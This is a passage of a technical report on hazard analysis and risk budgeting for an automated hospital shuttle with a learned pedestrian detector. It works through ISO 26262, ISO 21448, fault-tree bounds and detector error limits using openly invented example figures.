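|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

For the shuttle, a person crossing the road in dry daylight would probably belong in area 1. A person hidden behind a large box would belong in area 2, at least provisionally, once the team has thought of that scenario. Nobody can give an example from the bottom row, because naming a scenario makes it known.

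Finding a triggering condition can therefore move a scenario from area 3 to area 2. If the team then changes the design or restricts where the shuttle drives, the scenario may move to area 1. All the searches in this section can shrink area 3, which is especially valuable at the concept phase, when the team can still easily leave a road out of the loop.

However, the team cannot measure how much of area 3 remains, because the total number of conditions is unknown. Only 15 of the 122 conditions found in Zhu's workshops came up in more than one scenario, which suggests that further scenarios would have produced more. The eight clusters did recur, so the experts may have found most of the broad kinds of difficulty but missed many individual cases. Zhu concludes that nobody can prove such a list complete for an open environment.

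At this stage, even the known scenarios are hard to classify. Whether a scenario with a person under an umbrella is hazardous depends on a detector that nobody has trained yet, so some scenarios in area 2 will turn out to be harmless. Some in area 1 will turn out to be dangerous, perhaps because the detector has learned to rely on a background detail that is missing on the campus. The number of scenarios is also a poor measure of the danger, since one that occurs every afternoon can matter more than a hundred that each occur once a decade.

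Area 3 can also grow again after the analysis. If the hospital opens a nursery beside the loop, the shuttle will start to encounter lines of small children holding a rope, even though its camera, detector and brakes have not changed.

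## Rating the risk without a failure rate

A team with a long list of triggering conditions still has to decide which ones need action. Both road-vehicle standards define risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. Engineers can usually start from a failure rate when they estimate that probability for a brake valve, but a pedestrian detector that works as built has no failure rate, so the team has to estimate the probability another way.

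### Severity, exposure and controllability

Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, summarise the classes that a HARA under ISO 26262 uses for severity, exposure and controllability:

| Class | Severity | Exposure | Controllability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Incredible | Controllable in general |
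| 1 | Light to moderate injuries | Very low probability | Simply controllable |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Low probability | Normally controllable |
| 3 | Life-threatening injuries, survival uncertain | Medium probability | Difficult to control or uncontrollable |
| 4 | | High probability | |

Exposure is the probability of being in a situation where the malfunction could cause harm. It does not include the probability of the malfunction itself. Controllability is the ability of the people involved to avoid harm by reacting in time.

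The standard has a table that assigns an ASIL to each combination, and the level follows from the sum of the three class numbers. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower gets QM, for ordinary quality management. An event with a zero in any column needs no ASIL.

For the invented campus shuttle, the team would rate the event "does not brake for a pedestrian in its path". A collision at 25 km/h could kill a frail patient (severity 3), the shuttle meets pedestrians on every trip (exposure 4), and a patient on a bed cannot move away (controllability 3). These ratings add up to 10, which gives ASIL D. For a healthy visitor who sees the shuttle coming, the team might rate both severity and controllability 2, which would give ASIL B. The safety goal takes the higher of the two levels, ASIL D.

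Most of these ratings are expert judgements, and raters can disagree. *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (Stolte, Bagschik and colleagues, 2017) contains a complete HARA of the driverless road-works vehicle whose scenes Bagschik and colleagues had catalogued. Stolte's team investigated a few exposure figures, such as how often vehicles make emergency stops, but relied entirely on experts for severity and controllability.

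### What goes wrong with a learning component

#### Nobody at the wheel

In a conventional car, controllability mostly depends on the driver. Stolte and colleagues point out that in a driverless vehicle with no passengers, it depends on the surrounding traffic. Their vehicle drives itself at no more than 12 km/h, so the experts judged that the other people involved could generally control the situation if the vehicle did not react to an obstacle. They therefore rated obstacle detection QM. That seems fair for a driver who sees the vehicle approaching, but less so for someone changing a tyre with their back to it.

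*STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), which proposes a method for analysing driving automation that uses AI, warns that other road users often have limited control. Kramer and colleagues omit controllability from their rating. Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, would extend controllability to include the automated system, which can still brake until impact. This helps only if a separate sensor detects the danger, and the shuttle has no such sensor.

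#### Exposure that is also the cause

Exposure is a useful measure when the fault and the situation are unrelated. A brake cable can snap on any road, so the share of driving time with a pedestrian ahead indicates how often a snapped cable would matter. Low sun is different because it is part of the situation and also causes the error.

This makes the rating depend on how the team words the event. "Pedestrian ahead" has exposure 4 for the shuttle. If the team splits it into 20 combinations of people, light and weather, most of them might have exposure 2. Those events would then get ASIL B instead of D, although the shuttle, the campus and the pedestrians are the same. The detector is also most likely to make mistakes in the rare combinations.

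ISO 21448 partly separates the two roles. Putze and colleagues found that its diagrams include a fourth factor, "occurrence", for the probability of encountering a triggering condition. Exposure then refers only to the circumstances in which the resulting behaviour can hurt someone. But neither standard formally defines occurrence, and ISO 21448's definition of exposure still refers to failure modes, so Putze and colleagues wrote their own definitions of both terms.

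An automated vehicle can also change its own exposure. *The Quantitative Risk Norm* (Warg, Johansson and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a fault that limits braking to 4 m/s². In a car with a human driver, analysts estimate how often the driver would need to brake harder than that. An automated vehicle with information about the limit can drive more cautiously. If its designers have also specified that braking harder than 3 m/s² is uncomfortable, it will rarely get into situations that require more than 4 m/s². An exposure figure taken from human driving would therefore be wrong, and the vehicle's own exposure can't be measured at the concept phase because the finished vehicle does not exist yet.

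#### Rigour without an error rate

An ASIL determines how rigorously engineers must guard against faults, for example when reviewing and testing software. ISO 26262 also has numerical targets for random hardware failures, but none for how many pedestrians a working detector may miss. Developers could therefore follow every method recommended for ASIL D and still have a detector that misses five people in 1,000.

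Warg and colleagues point out that a safety goal with ASIL A can lead to requirements on thousands of software elements, each of which inherits ASIL A. The level stays the same however many elements could violate the goal, although the probabilities of a violation would add up. They think this matters little for most traditional vehicle functions, because those are simple, but could matter a great deal for automated driving.

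### Hazards from components rated QM

Abbaspour and colleagues at Qualcomm argue that a component rated QM can still cause a safety problem, although some engineers assume it cannot. Their example is a system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. Its software has to recognise from sensor data whether the car is on a suitable road.

In their HARA, the hazard is that the system becomes active on a road close to a motorway. They rated severity, exposure and controllability at 2 each, for a total of 6, which gives QM. They then analysed the same feature under ISO 21448. In this analysis, the car is on a road that resembles a motorway, the software wrongly locates it on the real motorway nearby, and the driver accepts the offer of hands-off driving. The car follows a wrong path and collides with something. Severity and controllability are again 2, but under ISO 21448 the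 hazard needs further assessment.

The results differ because ISO 21448 does not use exposure at this stage. A hazard drops out only if it is controllable in general or cannot injure anybody, and the team must set an acceptance criterion for every other hazard. (Abbaspour and colleagues sometimes write that a severity or a controllability above zero is enough to keep a hazard in the analysis, but their worked example correctly requires both.)

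They are right that a QM (quality management) label does not rule out hazards that arise without a failure, since the label concerns only protection against faults. Their example is weaker evidence that the hazard is serious, because they assume that the remaining risk exceeds the acceptance criterion.

Putze and colleagues question the ISO 21448 rule. They accept a qualitative rating at the concept phase, but find no stated reason for leaving out exposure or for reducing severity and controllability to zero or not zero. They consider this in some ways a step back from the ASIL. For the shuttle, almost every hazard on the list would rate above zero on both, from a collision with a patient to a passenger who stumbles when the shuttle brakes for a poster. The rule keeps the team from dismissing a rare hazard too early, but doesn't help them decide which hazard to work on first.

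### Acceptance criteria and validation targets

An acceptance criterion defines what level of risk is reasonable. ISO allows it to be a number, such as one accident per so many kilometres, or a comparison. For example, engineers could use a gust of wind, which drivers can handle, as the reference for limiting how far a lane-keeping system may wrongly push a car sideways. A validation target is a value the team uses to argue that the vehicle meets the criterion, such as no hazardous behaviour during an endurance run of a certain length. One criterion may need several targets.

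The definition of unreasonable risk refers to society's moral concepts, so engineers cannot derive the limit from the design alone. The limit is also becoming a legal matter. On 24 June 2026, the United Nations adopted its first global rules for fully autonomous vehicles, which take effect in January 2027 (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026). The rules require manufacturers to provide structured evidence that their system poses no unreasonable risk and to monitor it in service (Xinhua, *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role*, 2026).

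ISO 21448 lists several principles for setting a criterion. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, describe where the numbers can come from:

| Principle | Rule | Source of the number |
|---|---|---|
| As low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) | Reduce the risk until further measures are no longer reasonable | Study of what further measures are feasible |
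| At least as good overall (GAMAB or GAME, from the French) | Be no more dangerous than what exists already | Accident statistics, or the criteria for comparable systems |
| Positive risk balance (PRB) | Prevent more harm than the system causes | Analysis of how much risk the system removes |
| Minimal endogenous mortality (MEM) | Add very little to the lowest natural death rate of any age group | Mortality statistics |

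#### An example from emergency braking

ISO 21448 gives an example of a criterion for unnecessary braking by an automatic emergency braking system. The rate of unnecessary braking must not exceed the rate at which human drivers cause rear-end collisions. If all vehicles in a country drive M kilometres a year and have A such collisions, the average distance between collisions is M / A. With invented figures of 600 billion km and 300,000 collisions, this is 2 million km.

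The team can show statistically that the system meets a limit by driving a certain distance without a single false braking. If the limit is a rate R and the accepted chance of wrongly passing a bad system is α, the distance is −ln(α) / R. For 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and −ln(α) is about 3, so the required distance is about 6 million km.

That criterion is strict because false braking often harms nobody. ISO therefore suggests dividing the accepted rate of harm by the product of the probabilities that the situation is dangerous, that nobody controls it, and that the result is severe enough to count. Suppose another vehicle is close behind in a quarter of cases, its driver fails to stop in a fifth of those, and every collision is severe enough to count. The product is 0.05, so the system may brake falsely 20 times as often, or once every 100,000 km, and the test distance falls to 300,000 km.

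Putze and colleagues criticise this calculation because several kinds of behaviour can lead to the same harm. In their example, ice falls from a truck, and people in an automated car may be injured because the car was following too closely or because it swerved badly to avoid the ice. Both routes must therefore count towards the same limit. They also doubt that engineers can treat the probabilities as known from field data, since a car that takes motorways more often will meet more trucks.

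The same reasoning helps check whether a detailed requirement is strict enough. Abbaspour and colleagues give an example target of at most one undesired event per million kilometres. One of their example requirements allows the software to misjudge whether the road is suitable once in ten hours. At 100 km/h, that is once every 1,000 km, so at least 999 of every 1,000 misjudgements would have to be harmless or caught by other measures.

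#### Comparison with a human driver

For the shuttle, "at least as good" would naturally mean as good as the minibus it replaces. Suppose two human-driven minibuses have run for a total of 80,000 hours without hitting a pedestrian. The formula above shows only that their true collision rate is probably below 3 / 80,000, or about 0.00004 an hour. The hospital's record is therefore too short to support a stricter limit such as 0.00001. City statistics cover far more driving, but they come from faster roads with fewer patients, so the team would have to justify using them.

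### The quantitative risk norm

Warg and colleagues propose starting with the limits instead of the situations. They argue that listing every operational situation in a HARA for automated driving is "both intractable and unnecessary". It is intractable because the number of situations is virtually infinite unless the ODD is very narrow. They consider it unnecessary because the vehicle can avoid many situations through its own decisions, and designers can exclude others from the ODD.

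Their alternative is a risk norm, which works like a budget:

1. Define classes of consequence, such as light injuries, severe injuries and deaths, and set a maximum frequency for each.
2. Divide all possible incidents into types that do not overlap and leave nothing out, for example by who is involved and the speed of impact.
3. Estimate what share of each type leads to each class of consequence.
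4. Give each type a maximum frequency, so that the contributions to every class stay within its limit.

Each incident type becomes a safety goal with a maximum frequency. For example, one goal limits how often collisions with vulnerable road users at less than 10 km/h may occur. The norm can also include incidents without injuries, such as passing within a metre of a pedestrian at more than 10 km/h.

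For the shuttle, suppose the hospital accepts at most 4 serious or fatal injuries to pedestrians per million hours of driving. The team could divide the budget as follows, again with invented numbers:

| Collision with a pedestrian | Allowed per million hours | Share with serious or fatal injury | Serious or fatal injuries per million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10 km/h | 10 | 10% | 1 |
| 10 to 25 km/h | 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
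| Total | 15 | | 3.5 |

This is within the limit, but many people on the campus are ill or old. If 30% of the slow collisions cause serious injury, the total is 5.5, and the team has to reduce the allowed number of collisions.

The advantage is that the list of incidents is complete by construction, because every collision happens at some speed. Collisions from causes that nobody thought of still count against the budget. Warg and colleagues also point out that the budget needs ethical limits. A manufacturer could meet a budget for total deaths with a vehicle that was especially dangerous to children, which hardly anyone would accept.

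Warg and colleagues leave the numbers open and expect some people to object to a document that states how many deaths are acceptable. They reply that existing standards contain such limits implicitly, which can hide weaknesses. A more practical difficulty is that a budget doesn't help a designer identify problem conditions such as low sun. They accept that the team will still need to analyse scenarios, but as part of finding a solution. They go too far when they argue that an automated vehicle needs no separate analysis of its intended function because designers can define that function as "drive safely from A to B". That definition is safe, but somebody still has to find out when the detector will miss a patient.

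### Adding up the scenarios

Scenario-based rating gives engineers an estimate for each triggering condition, so they can see which contributes most and what to test. Warg and colleagues object that nobody can show the list of scenarios is complete. The two approaches seem to work best together, with the norm setting the limit and the scenarios showing how much of it the known causes are likely to use.

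Kramer and colleagues provide a calculation for this. It uses the combinations of conditions from their environment fault tree. The team estimates P(Z), the probability of the basic scenario. For each condition i, it also estimates how often the condition is present, eᵢ, and how often the error then passes up the tree, μᵢ. If nobody knows μᵢ, the team uses 1. The bound on the probability of the hazard is:

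B = P(Z) × the sum, over all combinations, of the product of μᵢ × eᵢ for the conditions in that combination

The team then assigns B to one of four probability classes, with upper limits of 10⁻⁷, 10⁻⁵, 10⁻³ and 1 per hour. A table combines this class with severity and shows whether the team needs risk-reducing measures and how strong they must be.

For the shuttle, the scenario is "pedestrian enters the path", and the hazard is that the detector has not reported the person by the time the shuttle is 11.5 m away. Suppose a pedestrian enters the path 0.1 times an hour. The other figures are shares of those encounters, also invented:

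| Combination | Share of encounters | Miss rate | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low sun, clear sky, driving towards the sun | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| Large carried object that hides the body | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Dusk and rain on the lens | 0.05 × 0.1 | 0.2 × 0.2 | 0.0002 |
| Sum | | | 0.0022 |

The bound is 0.1 × 0.0022 = 0.00022 per hour, or about once in 4,500 hours of driving. Low sun and large objects each contribute five times as much as dusk with rain.

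#### From the bound to a test

Suppose the team reserves 10 of the 15 collisions per million hours in its budget for late or missed detection. The target is then 0.00001 an hour, and the bound is 22 times the target. Kramer and colleagues show how to work back from such a target to the error rates. With an equal split, each combination may contribute 0.0000033 an hour. Low sun is present in 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002 encounters an hour, so the miss rate in low sun may be at most 0.0000033 / 0.002, or about 0.0017. The assumed rate of 0.05 is 30 times that limit.

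The formula for the braking test also works here, with encounters in place of kilometres. At 95% confidence, the team needs 3 / 0.0017, or about 1,800, independent encounters in low sun without a miss. Independence matters because 1,800 pictures of one visitor on one afternoon are closer to a single encounter.

The shuttle would meet a pedestrian in low sun once in 500 hours, so collecting 1,800 encounters in normal service would take 900,000 hours, three times the 300,000 hours needed to test the whole target directly. The calculation therefore saves effort only if the team can stage the encounters, with different people, clothes and places. Betschinske and colleagues assessed this kind of decomposition and nine other ways to shorten road testing, and concluded that none could fully replace it.

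A single miss fails the detector, so even one with half the permitted miss rate would fail the test about 78% of the time. The team may not simply add more encounters after a miss, because this would increase the chance of passing a bad detector. Three separate tests at 95% confidence guarantee only 85% confidence in the three results together. To keep 95% overall, the team would need about 2,460 encounters in low sun.

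The equal split is only a starting point. If low sun is the hardest condition to improve, the team can give it a larger share of the target and require better detector performance in the other conditions.

#### When the bound is too low

The calculation multiplies the shares for dusk and rain, which assumes they are independent. Suppose it often rains in the evening on this campus, so that both are present in 0.02 of encounters instead of 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005. That branch then grows fourfold, from 0.0002 to 0.0008, and the total rises to 0.00028 an hour, so the original figure was not an upper bound. Without data on how often dusk and rain coincide, the only safe value for their combined share is the smaller of the two shares, 0.05, which is ten times the product.

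The miss rates have the same problem. The tree includes this branch because darkness and blur may be worse together, so 0.2 × 0.2 is a poor guess. If the detector misses half of all people when both are present, the branch contributes 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01 and goes from being the least important branch to accounting for most of the risk. The total becomes 0.0012 an hour, more than five times the original figure.

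The sum counts an omitted branch as zero. Kramer and colleagues explicitly assume that the combinations cover the whole scenario, and Putze and colleagues need a similar assumption for their more general sum. Suppose one pedestrian in 100 crouches in front of the shuttle and the detector misses 30% of those who crouch. This branch adds 0.003 to the sum, more than the three listed branches together. A team that overlooks crouching would report less than half the risk that a more careful team reports for the same shuttle.

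The shuttle team can roughly check the bound against earlier tests, in which the detector missed five of every 1,000 pedestrians. The tree's three branches account for only 2.2 misses per 1,000 encounters. If the test rate applied on the campus, the shuttle would miss someone 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.0005 times an hour, more than twice the supposed bound. The comparison is loose, because most of the test pictures came from city streets and missing someone in one picture is not the same as reporting them too late. Still, the gap is large enough that the team has good reason to examine each picture in which the detector missed someone before relying on the tree.

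## Turning the findings into requirements and changes to the concept

By now the team has listed the hazards and the conditions that could cause them, and has roughly estimated the risk. It still has to decide what to change in the concept and what to require of the learning component.

A safety goal with an integrity level, such as "the shuttle brakes for any pedestrian in its path, ASIL D", sets no limit on how many people a working detector may miss. The detector's developers need a stated behaviour, the conditions in which it must hold and an error limit for each condition. For the invented campus shuttle, one such requirement could be:

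- Behaviour: the detector reports any pedestrian in the path by the time they are 11.5 m away.
- Condition: the shuttle is driving towards a low sun under a clear sky.
- Limit: the detector fails to do this in at most 1.7 of every 1,000 encounters.

The safety goal and its ASIL still apply, since the cable, the processor and the planner can still break or contain bugs. The limit on the miss rate comes from the hospital's risk budget, and the assumed miss rate in low sun was 30 times higher than that limit. When a detector is that far above its limit, better training may not be enough, and the team should consider changing the concept.

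### Measures and their side effects

| Measure | What speaks for it | What it can cause |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow the ODD | Removes the condition without needing a better detector | People travel in a more dangerous way; the vehicle stops in a bad place when it reaches the boundary |
| Drive more slowly or keep more distance | Also helps with causes that nobody has thought of | Other drivers overtake; trips take longer |
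| Add a different kind of sensor | Can work where the first sensor does not | More false alarms or more misses, depending on how the software combines the two |
| Detect the condition while driving and reduce the function | Keeps the full service in good conditions | The monitor overlooks the condition, or slows the vehicle abruptly |
| Hand over to a person | People can judge situations that no designer foresaw | The person reacts late or has stopped paying attention |
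| Change the surroundings | Works however good or bad the detector is | Barriers hide people or block ambulances |

A narrower ODD protects people only if something recognises its boundary. Abbaspour and colleagues, whose hands-off driving system could switch itself on beside a motorway, recommend activation rules that favour refusing when the evidence is unclear. They also require different kinds of sensing to confirm that the car is inside its ODD. As a result, the system will sometimes refuse to activate on a suitable road, which is a nuisance but seldom dangerous if the driver is still steering.

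A monitor can also check for errors directly. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes one called FAME, which compares a learning component's behaviour with formal specifications and triggers a safe state when it detects a violation. The argument for FAME is that engineers can verify the monitor by conventional means even if they cannot verify the network. But the monitor covers only what someone has specified, and partial coverage may not be enough. If a monitor recognised low sun 90% of the time and stopped the shuttle whenever it did, the detector would still miss 5 people per 1,000 low-sun encounters, three times the limit.

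Handing control to a person worked badly in Tempe, and it is harder when that person is remote. If a dispatcher needs five seconds to understand a video image, the shuttle travels 35 m in that time at full speed. A dispatcher can therefore help a shuttle that has already stopped, but can't prevent a collision.

Vehicle engineers do not usually control the surroundings, so they can easily overlook the option of changing them. For example, moving the ambulance parking bay would address the hazard of visitors stepping out from behind a parked ambulance, which a better detector could not do.

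### Three options for the shuttle

Suppose the team considers three ways to deal with low sun.

| Option | Main benefit | New hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Drive at 15 km/h when facing a low sun | Shuttle stops within 5.0 m instead of 11.5 m | A driver overtakes the slow shuttle and hits a pedestrian hidden in front of it |
| Add a lidar | Lidar can report an object without recognising it as a person | Shuttle brakes for steam from the laundry vent, and standing passengers fall |
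| Suspend the service in low sun | No encounters in that condition | Patients walk along the same road, where the sun also dazzles human drivers |

At 15 km/h, or 4.17 m/s, the shuttle stops in 5 m, covering 2.1 m during the half-second delay and 2.9 m while braking. If glare keeps the detector from recognising someone until they are 8 m away, the shuttle now stops in time. If the detector never recognises them, the shuttle hits them with 36% of the energy it would have had at 25 km/h. But the shuttle now takes 24 seconds to travel 100 m instead of 14.4, so more people may step out during each trip.

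The benefit of the lidar depends on how the planner uses it. Suppose the camera misses 50 people per 1,000 in low sun and the shuttle brakes if either sensor reports something. If their errors are independent, the lidar may miss up to 34 per 1,000 and the pair still meets the limit, because 0.05 × 0.034 = 0.0017. But if spray covers both sensors in one encounter out of 100, and both then miss the person, those misses alone are six times the limit. Braking only when both sensors report something would reduce needless braking, but the shuttle would then miss about 82 people per 1,000, more than with the camera alone.

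Suspending the service would not be enough to meet the target, although it looks like the safest option. The other two branches of the fault tree would remain, and together they give 0.00012 missed or late detections an hour, 12 times the target. Suspension needs no new sensor, since the team can calculate the sun's position from a clock and a map, but the team would have to treat cloudy afternoons as sunny ones.

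On these invented numbers, the lidar seems the best single measure because it could also help with people hidden behind large boxes. The lower speed is a sensible addition on the west-facing road because it makes collisions less severe even when nobody predicted their causes. Suspending the service could be the fallback for days when the lidar is out of order.

### Back to the item definition

Each of these decisions changes the system that the team analysed, so the description has to change too. Under ISO 21448, a team that finds the risk too high modifies the function and repeats the analysis. For the shuttle, the revised description would contain at least these changes:

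- Functional range: at most 15 km/h on the west-facing road when the sun is low.
- Architecture: the lidar sends the planner a list of objects, and the planner brakes if either sensor reports something in the path.
- Monitoring: a clock sets the speed limit, and the dispatcher learns of any lidar failure.
- Foreseeable misuse: the dispatcher overrides the speed limit to make up a delay; pedestrians learn that the slow shuttle always stops and walk in front of it.

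The new entries need to be analysed too. An FMEA should cover the lidar's hardware, and a HAZOP should cover its list of objects. Steam, previously only a cause of condensation on the camera, is now also a triggering condition for the lidar. STPA has a new control action, "limit the speed", which can come too late. If the shuttle turns into the sun at 25 km/h and only then slows down, it drives the most dangerous metres at full speed. Slowing gently at 1 m/s² takes about 15 m, so the limit has to begin that far before the corner.

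The second round is usually smaller than the first because most hazards have not changed. Skipping it would still be a mistake, because the steam problem did not exist until the team fixed the sun problem.

### From a limit for the vehicle to a limit for the detector

The budget concerns collisions, but the developers can only control the detector's output. Model-based SOTIF Analysis of Failures and Errors (MoSAFE), a method for vehicles that combine learned and conventional software, provides a way to get from one to the other. The team divides the permitted collision rate among scenarios that do not overlap and reserves a share for scenarios it has overlooked. For each scenario, the collision rate is the product of three factors:

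rate of the scenario × probability of the hazardous behaviour in it × probability that this behaviour leads to a collision

The last factor is hard to estimate, so the team can set it to 1, which errs on the safe side. The team then divides the scenario's share of the budget by the scenario's rate to get the limit for the hazardous behaviour. It splits this limit among the components that could cause the behaviour, and among the conditions that affect each component.

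The shuttle's fault tree has three branches, and the team had divided its whole target among them, leaving nothing for misses in ordinary conditions. Suppose it now splits the target of 10 per million hours four ways, with 2.5 for each branch and 2.5 for everything else:

| Condition | Encounters per hour | Misses allowed per 1,000 encounters |
|---|---|---|
| Low sun, clear sky, driving towards the sun | 0.002 | 1.25 |
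| Large object hides the body | 0.001 | 2.5 |
| Dusk with rain on the lens | 0.0005 | 5 |
| Everything else | 0.0965 | 0.026 |

The limit for ordinary conditions is by far the strictest, because the shuttle meets most people in them. Testing it would take about 115,000 encounters without a miss. A different split of the budget could relax this limit a little by tightening the others, but no split would make it easy to meet. This is another reason for the lidar, since two reasonably independent sensors can together meet a limit that neither could meet alone.

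### Why requirements concern sequences of errors

A detector processes many images during an encounter. Missing a person in one image rarely matters, but a series of misses that lasts too long does. The SOTIF Temporal Error and Failure Model (STEAM), on which MoSAFE is based, adds this element of time to the cause-and-effect model of ISO 21448.

STEAM refines the wrong output in that model into a *hazardous error sequence*, a series of errors over time. This sequence may cause further error sequences in later components. The chain ends in hazardous vehicle behaviour, such as a two-second interruption in braking. Engineers specify whole classes of error sequences as patterns, for example "at least 19 missed detections in 150 images".

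STEAM also sorts the conditions in a scenario by what they affect. A pedestrian in the shuttle's path affects both the camera image and whether the behaviour does harm. Low sun affects only the image, while a cyclist close behind affects only whether the behaviour does harm, because the camera faces forwards. A team needs only the conditions that affect harm to rate severity, and can add the others when it looks for causes.

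#### The derivation

MoSAFE starts from the vehicle's behaviour and works back to the detector. In the published example, a car travelling at 15 m/s towards a stationary vehicle 117.5 m ahead should brake gently, at 1 m/s², and stop 5 m short. The analysts first show that this intended behaviour is safe, then interrupt the braking in a model and calculate the result. They assume that, in the worst case, the car accelerates during the interruption whenever it is below its top speed. They also assume that it brakes at up to 8 m/s² afterwards.

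| Total interruption | Highest possible impact speed | Severity class |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1.97 s | No collision | – |
| 1.97 to 2.29 s | 5.3 m/s | S0 |
| 2.29 to 2.76 s | 7.8 m/s | S1 |
| 2.76 to 3.57 s | 10.3 m/s | S2 |
| More than 3.57 s | 15 m/s | S3 |

Several short interruptions are never worse than a single interruption of the same total length at the worst moment. For example, two interruptions totalling 4 seconds led to an impact at 6 m/s, which a single interruption of 2.39 seconds could also cause. The analysts can therefore limit only the total length of the interruptions and ignore how they are spread. The severity classes apply to occupants wearing seat belts. The shuttle team would need different figures, because an impact at 5.3 m/s can seriously injure a pedestrian.

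Next, the analysts work out what input would make each component produce the dangerous output. Computer scientists call the broadest such condition the *weakest precondition*. In the example, the planner stops braking whenever the tracker, which follows objects from image to image, reports no vehicle ahead, so the gaps in the tracker's output follow the same pattern as the interruptions in braking. The tracker keeps an object on its list for a few images after the last detection, so it can fill gaps in the detections but never adds any. A dangerous sequence at its output therefore requires at least as many misses by the detector.

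The result is a requirement that developers can test. With ten images a second, a collision from this cause is possible only if the detector misses the vehicle in at least 19 of the 150 images. The developers must limit how often that happens. They estimate the rate by testing the network on recorded data for each combination of conditions, without looking inside it.

#### How well the prediction held

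The method's developers checked a similar prediction with real driving software in a detailed simulator. Their model, adjusted to that software, predicted that 16 or fewer missed images in a row would be safe. In simulation, 23 misses caused no collision in 100 runs, 24 caused a collision in 17 runs, and 27 caused one every time. The predicted limit was conservative mainly because the simulated car accelerated less than the developers had assumed.

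They then proposed limiting the probability of 24 or more misses in 56 images. That limit leaves no margin, and 100 runs without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of about 3%. At the concept phase, when the software does not yet exist, the calculated figure of 16 seems better.

They also argue that error rates for each group of conditions would be enough to show that the risk is acceptable. The team wouldn't need to know what triggers a miss, which may be some detail of the background that nobody can describe. This argument is convincing for a finished detector with plenty of test data. But before a detector exists, there are no error rates to estimate, and a team that hasn't identified low sun as a problem has no reason to slow the shuttle on the west-facing road.

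#### A sequence requirement for the shuttle

Suppose the shuttle's camera takes ten images a second, a person standing in the path comes into view at 30 m, and the planner brakes after three consecutive detections. At 25 km/h, the shuttle takes about 26 images before it reaches the 11.5 m point. The hazardous pattern is that those 26 images contain no three consecutive detections, and the limits per 1,000 encounters apply to this pattern. At 15 km/h, the detector has about 60 images, which is a further benefit of the lower speed.

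A limit on the miss rate per image would be misleading. Successive images show the same person in the same light a tenth of a second apart, so a detector that misses the person in one image is likely to miss them in the next. If the misses were independent, a detector that missed a person in 10% of images would practically never miss the same person 26 times in a row.

### Does one limit hold in every condition?

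A supplier may assume that a detector shown to meet its target on a dry day will also meet it in rain. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, tested this kind of assumption for software that detects cars in lidar data. They combined four separately trained networks and measured how much the networks disagreed on each car's position or how unsure they were that the car existed. The software rejected detections whose uncertainty exceeded a threshold. The target was that, on average, at most 1% of the accepted detections in a frame would be wrong.

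They chose thresholds in one condition and used them unchanged in another. The conditions differed in distance (near or far objects), weather (clear or rain), or public data set (KITTI or nuScenes, each with its own detector). At the 1% limit, the thresholds clearly missed the target in every repetition for only one move between the data sets, and in some repetitions after a change of distance. At a looser 10% limit, they also missed it in most repetitions when moved to far objects or to rain.

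Where a threshold still met the 1% limit, it did so by rejecting most detections. It kept at most 29% of the correct ones, so the planner would have had no information about the other cars. Patel and Jung therefore call for a second target, on missed objects. A common quality score, which measures how well uncertainty separates correct from wrong detections, would not have revealed the problem in rain. It rose slightly from 0.844 to 0.856, while the average share of wrong detections among those accepted rose from 9% to 17%.

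All of these results rest on the assumption that frames are independent, although successive frames show nearly the same scene. When Patel and Jung counted whole recordings instead, only 5 of 240 tests were conclusive, and those five showed only that the 10% limit was met. Testing a threshold at 1% takes at least 368 independent recordings without a wrong detection. The nuScenes validation set has 150, including 24 made in daytime rain. The study is therefore weak evidence that targets are missed in rain, and stronger evidence that popular data sets are too small to show that targets are met. It also covers only one type of network, and the nuScenes detector, trained for about half the usual time, found only 40% of the labelled cars.

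Patel and Jung connect each verdict to an action. If the target is not met in a condition, the supplier can choose a separate threshold for that condition, provided the vehicle can recognise it while driving. Otherwise, the manufacturer can restrict the ODD or add a measure elsewhere in the vehicle. If the data are insufficient, the team should treat the condition as unverified and record more. For the shuttle, that means planning the low-sun recordings now, early enough to wait for the right season.

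### How often and how badly

An error limit can also hide differences in how serious the errors are. Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), in *When and How Severely*, tested Alpamayo R1, a 10-billion-parameter driving model that turns camera images into a planned path and a short written explanation. They ran it on 1,996 recorded driving clips and repeated each clip with eight disturbances, including fog, darkening and four levels of random pixel noise.

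They defined the safe noise level as the highest at which the path's average error grew by less than 15%. On a scale that ended at 70, this level was 50 for all clips together and for lane keeping, but 70 for clips with stop signals or intersections. However, when noise or another disturbance changed the model's explanation, 11.8% of the resulting path changes at stop signals fell into the two most severe of six bands, compared with 2.9% in lane keeping. A single noise limit would therefore hide that the model makes its worst errors in some of the situations where it appears most robust.

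The difference in severity looks more reliable than the difference in tolerance. When Priyadershi and Frtunikj repeatedly resampled the clips, stop signals reached the higher noise level only 56% of the time. They also suggest that failures at stop signals are rare, but the explanation changed in about 25% of the disturbed runs there, compared with 26% in lane keeping. Severity here means the distance between two planned paths, because there were no collisions to count. Both researchers work for NVIDIA, which made the model, and they tested only this model on one data set.

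They propose giving each scenario two entries, one for the conditions the system tolerates and one for the share of severe errors. The shuttle team could similarly set separate limits for detecting someone slightly too late and for never detecting them, because the impact speeds differ so much.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 asks for

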